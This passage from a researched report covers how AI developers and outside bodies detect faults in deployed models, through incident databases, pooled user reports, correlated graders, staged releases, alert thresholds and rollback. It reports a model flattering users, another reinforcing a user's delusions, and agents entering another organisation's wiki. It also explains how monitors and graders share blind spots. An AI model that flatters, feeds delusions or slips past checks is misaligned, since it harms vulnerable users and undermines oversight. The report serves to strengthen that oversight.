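2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could have done so, and unrelated events.
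3. The models classify each article in the same way. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common classification wins.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software looks for similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether they describe the same incident.

The description names models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so the OECD may have changed some of these steps. It also says the monitor produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

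### Why press coverage makes the databases late and selective

The OECD's software runs every day and processes events from one to four days earlier, but the press may not report a fault until months after it begins. A monitor that relies on news could not have listed the activity of OpenAI's agents on DseWiki until outside researchers reported it, 103 days after it began. The press noticed the flattering GPT-4o update much sooner, but OpenAI also rolled it back quickly, so an entry would probably have appeared at about the time the rollback finished.

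The monitor can also count one incident several times, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a death, a lawsuit and a verdict months apart could become three incidents. Human editors can attach all three to one record, which is more accurate but takes more work.

Neither approach gives a good measure of how long developers take to detect faults. Atherton and McGregor warn that an incident, its discovery and its publication may be months or years apart. The AI Incident Database's editors record the date of the harm if they can find it, and use the date of publication only as a last resort. The standard fields don't include the date on which the developer recognised the fault, so a researcher has to look for it in the original reports.

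Press coverage also affects which incidents enter the database. Atherton and McGregor expect it to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few that happened inside private organisations. A company may have many entries simply because it sells many products. They therefore advise against using incident counts to compare companies' safety.

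Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, such as privacy and child safety, and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing while others' is shrinking. A theme's share can shrink even if the harm doesn't. If privacy accounts for 100 of 500 reports one year and 100 of 1,000 the next, its share halves although the number of reports is the same.

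### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study how well organisations monitor their AI systems. They started with 1,365 records and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding categories such as scams, deliberate misuse and pure misinformation. They then used a program to compare each incident with the monitoring and reporting provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST.

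Organisations had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had brought the other 456 to light. The two groups scored very differently:

| | Detected internally (24) | Detected by outsiders (456) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring duty | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

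The counts in the first row are 21 of 24 incidents against 24 of 456, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of better compliance and plausibly contributes to it. They add that organisations with good monitoring may simply be better run.

The gap comes partly from how compliance was measured. To judge whether an organisation met the EU's monitoring duty, the program checked how the incident came to light and searched the reports for words about monitoring. Organisations that detected an incident themselves therefore scored better partly because self-detection counted towards the score.

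The NIST result is consistent with this. Internally detected incidents did only 1.65 times as well on the NIST score, compared with 16.5 times under the EU duty. This is partly because the NIST score also covers actions such as withdrawing a system, which many organisations did after outsiders had exposed it. The program found evidence of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of all 480 incidents, typically after the harm had happened.

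The 5% figure doesn't measure how often organisations find their own faults either. If a developer finds a fault and quietly fixes it, the press has nothing to report, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 faults occur, and developers find half of them first. If 20 of those 500 become public, and so do 380 of the 500 that outsiders find, the database will contain 400 incidents. Only 5% of them will be internal detections, although the true share is 50%. The database's rule on near misses has a similar effect, because it excludes most cases where a system's own safeguards worked.

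Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet checked the program's coding against expert judgement. The program also relied on what the reports mentioned, and journalists rarely describe a company's monitoring arrangements. It found evidence of a data protection assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, which probably reflects what journalists write about more than what companies do.

"Compliance" is also a misleading word here. The EU's monitoring duty applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed most of its rules for those systems until December 2027. Some incidents in the sample happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The study measures whether public reports describe something like the monitoring that the law will require.

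The study shows that outsiders revealed nearly all the incidents in this public record. To estimate how many faults developers catch first, researchers would need the developers' internal incident logs, including faults fixed before anyone complained.

### Pooling reports from the people affected

Dai and colleagues propose a scheme called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular AI system report problems with it directly to an administrator. The administrator pools the reports over time and acts if they show a pattern. An incident database, by contrast, collects separate news events about any AI system, so it can do little more than count them by type. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like theirs in mainstream use for AI.

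People can report a problem even if they have never used the system. A loan applicant could report a bank's algorithm, and a relative could report that a chatbot has been telling someone for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". Relatives' reports would be particularly useful for delusions, because people often don't recognise their own.

The choice of administrator affects how quickly a report can lead to a correction:

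| Administrator | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows what it changed and can roll it back | May ignore the findings or keep them secret |
| An organisation that uses the system | Sees the system at work and can change its own rules for using it | Depends on the developer to correct the model |
| An outside body, such as a charity or government agency | Can apply public or legal pressure | Sees little beyond the reports, and may run out of money |

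Many developers already have complaint channels, but answering complaints one by one isn't enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from them.

Dai and colleagues suggest that users informally pooled their reports on X during the GPT-4o episode in April 2025. Likes and reposts showed that many people had noticed the same flattery and agreed that it was bad. Accounts of delusions on Reddit remained individual stories, which may be one reason OpenAI responded to them more slowly. Another reason is that OpenAI could roll back the April update but had no such simple remedy for the delusions. Funny or shocking faults also get more attention on social media, so a dull fault that affects a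 small group may get none.

Analysing informal posts together can reveal problems early. Dai and colleagues cite their own study of ChatGPT's main Reddit community, which found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They believe somebody could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. OpenAI publicly acknowledged GPT-4o's failures with vulnerable users only about 15 months after the release. However, the posts showed how people used the model and didn't measure how many of them it harmed.

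### When a pattern counts as evidence

The administrator has to decide which results will lead to action, preferably before the reports arrive. For some purposes, grouping similar comments and reading them may be enough. One hospital system did this with clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that could endanger patients.

An accusation of discrimination needs stronger evidence. In the loan example, the administrator could test whether applicants from any one group report problems more often than they would if the algorithm treated everyone alike. The test has to allow for some groups being more willing to complain than others. If the difference is too large for that to explain, the administrator investigates.

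Reports keep arriving, so the administrator will want to repeat the test. If it runs an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate on each week's new reports, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%, even when nothing is wrong (1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93). Dai and colleagues therefore recommend a sequential test, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the administrator checks the reports.

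### What reporting on medicines can teach

Medicine has long used pooled reports. In the United States, the CDC and the FDA run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems that follow a vaccination. A single report proves very little, since people also fall ill by coincidence. So analysts look for a symptom that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate whether the vaccine caused it.

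Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among people who had received COVID-19 vaccines, and described them in case studies. Analyses that drew on VAERS reports later helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that the reports could have confirmed this sooner if analysts had broken them down by demographic group from the start. The same applies to AI, where a fault that affects only teenagers, or only people writing in Thai, may not be noticeable in reports from all users combined.

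*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system that combines mandatory reports from AI developers with voluntary reports from users. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also calls for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and for an agency to investigate incidents.

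Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widening it later, because reporting systems in other fields have collected so many irrelevant reports that the important ones were hard to find. But a short list will miss new kinds of fault, which user reports are best at revealing. To catch these, a form could ask about the listed harms first and then leave space for anything else.

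They also warn that many people don't report vaccine reactions even when the law requires it. Confidentiality can help. For example, NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the US aviation regulator so that people can admit mistakes more easily.

This kind of reporting is harder for AI than for vaccines. A vaccine stays much the same from one patient to the next, doctors can test for myocarditis, and health authorities know roughly how many doses people have received. A developer may change a chatbot between two reports without telling anyone, and no medical test can show that it flattered someone. Reports would be more useful if they included the conversation and when it took place. The developer could then look up which version of the model and system prompt produced the answer, but an outside administrator would need the developer's help.

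### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety analysts often compare reports with a figure called the reporting odds ratio. It shows whether one kind of harm takes up an unusually large part of the reports about a product. Here is how it could work for AI models, with invented numbers:

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
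| Other models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The analyst divides model A's odds by the odds for the other models:

(30 ÷ 970) ÷ (100 ÷ 9,900) ≈ 3.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that the harm is no more prominent among reports about model A than among the rest. To see whether chance could explain a ratio of 3.1, the analyst calculates the standard error of its natural logarithm:

√(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) ≈ 0.21

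Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting back from logarithms, gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 4.6. The whole interval is above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of 30 reports, the smallest in the table.

This holds for a single comparison that the analyst chose in advance. A routine search across many models and kinds of harm needs a stricter threshold, just as a search through many recent changes does.

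### Why the ratio gives no rate of harm

The ratio doesn't show how many people model A harmed. The 30 reports represent 3,000 people if one affected person in 100 sends a report, and 300,000 if only one in 10,000 does.

The ratio can't even show that model A is more harmful than its competitors. Suppose model A has 100 million users and the other models together have another 100 million. Model A then gets 0.3 reports of this harm per million users, and the others get one per million. Model A's users report the harm less often, but the ratio is still 3.1 because they report other problems at an even smaller fraction of the competitors' rate.

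Events that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour can also change the ratio:

| Event | Reports of the harm for model A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 1,000 | 3.1 |
| A news story prompts 30 more people to report the harm | 60 of 1,030 | 6.1 |
| A price rise brings 2,000 other complaints | 30 of 3,000 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the harm is as common as before, but the signal has disappeared. An administrator can prevent this by excluding price complaints from the calculation.

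Organised complaints can create a false signal. If only 10 of model A's 1,000 reports described the harm, the ratio would be 1.0. Twenty people who agreed to send false reports could raise it to about 3. Dai and colleagues are concerned about such campaigns, which already happen on review sites, where groups flood a product with bad ratings. An administrator can make them harder by asking for the conversation and having the developer confirm that it took place. People could still provoke a bad answer on purpose, but the conversation would often show this.

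Publicity is harder to deal with because many of the reports it prompts are genuine. People may not have realised that others had the same experience, or that they could report it. If the conversation dates show that the harmful answers were spread over the months before the news story, people are probably reporting old problems, and the harm itself may not have increased. If the dates show that the harmful answers began shortly after a model update, the update may be the cause, whatever prompted the reports.

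User reports can help the developer decide which harm to look for. To measure how often that harm occurs, the developer has to examine a random sample of model A's conversations, including those that nobody complained about. If 20 of 100,000 sampled conversations contain the harm, the rate is about one in 5,000, regardless of how many people reported it.

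## How separate signals combine into one warning system

User reports, repeated tests, traffic monitoring and staff use each miss some faults. A developer can run several together and hope that one catches what the others miss. This works less well if they tend to miss the same faults.

### Independent and shared failures

If three checks each catch 70% of faults and fail independently, all three miss a fault 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

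Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to all three, and that each check catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% of all faults (0.8 × 0.875), so anyone who tests the checks one at a time will notice no difference. Together, however, they miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

A fourth check of the same kind would lower the share of missed faults only slightly, to 20.0%. A much weaker check that catches just 30% of faults, but catches those invisible to the existing checks as often as any others, would lower it to 14.1%. A developer with three good graders may therefore gain more from a mediocre complaints channel than from another grader.

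Blind spots like these affected two of the cases above. OpenAI's ratings, preference tests and usage figures for GPT-4o all improved when the model flattered people, and Anthropic's code reviews and tests all missed a Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always coincide. The paper covers methods of making models safe, such as training on human feedback, but the same arithmetic applies to alarms. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often.

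Real checks usually fall between these extremes. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, running 48 versions on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

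Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed less than once in the million cases. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Alarms can share failures for a similar reason. If a developer's written rules don't describe flattery clearly, every grader that works from them may miss it.

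### Why several AI graders may count as one

Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, and graders from different companies might seem independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by asking models to pick the better of two answers. They calculated how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

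Adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but this number doesn't measure accuracy. On one dataset, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. The experiment also didn't test fault detection in live traffic, where the correlations may be different.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models grading other models also tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, especially from models by the same company.

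A developer can look for shared blind spots by keeping a collection of confirmed faults, including those that outsiders found, and running every check on it. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify judges' shared mistakes. The collection can't reveal blind spots for kinds of faults that nobody has found.

### How many signals should agree

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the three checks raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks, independently of the others. The developer can act when any one goes off, or wait until two or all three go off in the same week.

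| Rule | Faults caught if the checks are independent | Faults caught with the shared blind spot | Weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 97.3% | 79.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 78.4% | 76.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 34.3% | 53.6% | 0.01% |

It makes sense to require more signals for more disruptive actions. Reading a sample of conversations takes little effort, so one signal should be enough to prompt it. A rollback affects everyone, so the developer might wait for two signals unless the possible harm is severe. The two signals should differ in kind, such as a grader's count and a tester's complaint, because two similar graders may make the same mistakes.

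### What a staged release can find

If a harm occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing none in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer therefore needs about 3/p responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The table applies this rule to a service with ten million responses a day.

| Frequency of the harm | Responses needed | Time in a 1% trial | Time on the full service |
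|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days | 7 hours |

These times assume that the developer recognises every case. If its checks catch only 70% of them, the 30 days become 43.

By the same rule, a developer that finds no harm in n responses can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. After two days of a 1% trial, or 200,000 responses, without finding harm, the harm could still occur up to 15 times per million responses, or 150 times a day on the full service.

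Multiple messages from the same user aren't independent chances to detect a fault. If a fault affects only one user in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual setting, a trial needs about 30,000 users to be likely to include an affected one, however many messages each user sends. A delusion that takes weeks to develop can't appear in a three-day trial of any size. A trial also won't expose a fault that improves the measures the developer is watching, as flattery did in OpenAI's A/B tests.

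### The cost of waiting for a trial

A small trial limits how often a rare fault causes harm while the developer investigates, though it only delays the first case. If the developer takes five days to confirm a one-in-a-million harm and roll back the model, the harm will occur about 50 more times on the full service, but probably at most once in a 1% trial.

However, everyone outside the trial has to wait for the update. If there is a 10% chance that the update contains such a fault, the 30-day trial would prevent about five harmful responses on average. But if the update also repairs an old fault that harms two people a day, that fault will harm about 60 more people during the trial. With these numbers, the trial does more harm than good.

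By contrast, a trial would probably reveal a one-in-10,000 fault within seven hours. With the same 10% risk and five-day investigation, it would prevent about 500 harmful responses on average. A reasonable plan is therefore to hold a short trial to catch common faults, then widen the release in steps while the checks keep running. At 10% of traffic, the developer would need three days to see a one-in-a-million harm, instead of 30 days at 1%. It might still wait the full 30 days if the harm could be a death and the update only made the model slightly better at maths.

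### Deciding in advance what an alarm will trigger

Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is when somebody detects an anomaly. Companies that run large online services have more practice responding to anomalies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft handles incidents. One of Microsoft's monitors raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within 60 minutes. The alert names the service and links to a troubleshooting guide, and engineers resolved incidents faster when they had one.

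It is harder to set an alert threshold for bad answers than for failed calls. In the study, the share of incidents reported by people rather than monitors was almost three times as high for generative AI as for Microsoft's other cloud services, and invalid answers were often reported by users. Monitoring has probably improved since February 2024, when the data end.

A developer could still write similar rules for model behaviour. The table gives an invented set, based on faults from earlier cases.

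| Severity | Example | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | An agent enters another organisation's system | One credible alert | Page the on-call person, who pauses the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Medium | A new version flatters users | Two different kinds of signal | Stop widening the release that day, and roll back within a day if the signals remain unexplained |
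| Low | An odd word becomes common | Its rate doubles from a fixed baseline | Name a person to count it weekly and set a date for a review |

The review date matters because low-severity problems tend to linger. At Microsoft, they took longer to resolve than any other incidents. Many are probably harmless, but a habit like the goblins can grow while nobody is responsible for it.

Setting thresholds before the results arrive makes it harder to explain away a warning, the way OpenAI explained away its testers' warnings in April 2025. Sidhu and colleagues recommend documenting how many false alarms and missed faults the developer will tolerate. They advise recalibrating thresholds regularly, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every major change to the system. They also suggest setting a target for the average time to detect a fault, with a consequence for missing it, such as an external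 audit.

### Who can roll back, and whether it works

An on-call engineer who has to get an executive's approval at three in the morning can't act within 30 minutes. The engineer needs the authority to roll back an update alone, before anyone has proved that there is a fault. If a day with the fault does ten times as much damage as a day without the update, rolling back is the better choice whenever the probability of a fault is above 1 in 10. The company should also protect engineers whose rollbacks turn out to have been unnecessary, or few will use the authority.

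Developers publish little about how they respond to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found that about half of the policies they reviewed described a dedicated incident response framework. Amazon has round-the-clock security centres. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer accountable for interim measures if a model's capabilities exceed its safety thresholds. OpenAI and Cohere mention response plans without giving operational details. None of the survey's summaries identifies a person who can roll back a released model without anyone else's approval, although the companies may have internal rules about this.

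Rollback is useful partly because it is faster than a proper repair. In the Microsoft study, code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code, compared with 15.2% by rolling back.

A rollback can fail if the old model no longer works with newer tools, prompts or server software. The developer can check this by regularly sending a small share of traffic to the previous version. It should also time a rehearsal of the whole rollback, because OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o safely. If the rehearsal takes a day, the developer also needs a faster first measure, such as a prompt edit.

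People who report a fault should get a reply, because someone who never hears back has little reason to report the next one. Staff can also use the reply to ask for the conversation and the time it took place, and later to ask whether the repair worked. Reports from people are harder to send to the right team than alerts from monitors. At Microsoft, teams had to pass about 14% of the incidents that people reported to another team, compared with 9% of those from monitors. A form that records the product and model version would probably help.

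### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms start to dismiss them. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of alerts from generative AI monitors were false, compared with 3.8% for other services, and that false alarms delayed work on real incidents. When classifiers look for rare faults in conversations, almost all of their alarms can be false.

Making one check more sensitive can cause the whole system to miss more faults. Suppose a check catches 80% of faults and reviewers recognise 90% of its true alarms, so the developer learns of 72% of faults. If lowering the threshold raises the share of faults caught to 90% but produces so many more alarms that reviewers recognise only 60% of the true ones, the developer learns of only 54% of faults.

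Fatigue can also cause several alarms to be missed together. If a classifier, a repeated test and a complaints channel all send their alarms to the same tired person, that person can miss all three. The developer can reduce the risk by sending different kinds of alarm to different people, but this makes it harder for anyone to notice that two weak signals concern the same fault. A shared log of open alarms would help people see the connection.

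Sidhu and colleagues suggest merging duplicate alerts and ranking the rest by priority. They would forbid any filter that hides high-severity alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Keeping new kinds of anomaly visible matters because software that learns from past false alarms may treat an unfamiliar fault as another false alarm.

### Commercial reasons for ignoring a warning

A company can also understand a warning and not want to act on it. Participants in the NIST workshops described a culture of moving fast even in high-stakes fields, and said customers may not pay extra for monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that companies have few incentives to disclose incidents, and that being open about a model's data can expose them to legal claims.

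The pressure to keep users can disable several layers at once. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance. They list unwillingness to accept this loss among the failures that many safety techniques may share. A manager who fears losing users can discount a grader's count, a tester's doubts and a customer's complaint for the same reason, even if the three signals are statistically independent.

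Targets can make the problem worse. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become unreliable once people try to control them. For example, if a team's bonus depends on having few incidents, its members have a reason to raise the alarm threshold or rate incidents as less severe.

Some warnings should be overruled, since many are false and a rollback can remove real improvements. But the person who overrules a warning should not be someone whose success depends on the launch, and they should record their reason and a date to review the decision. After a year, the company could count how many of the overruled warnings had been right and adjust how much weight it gives later ones.
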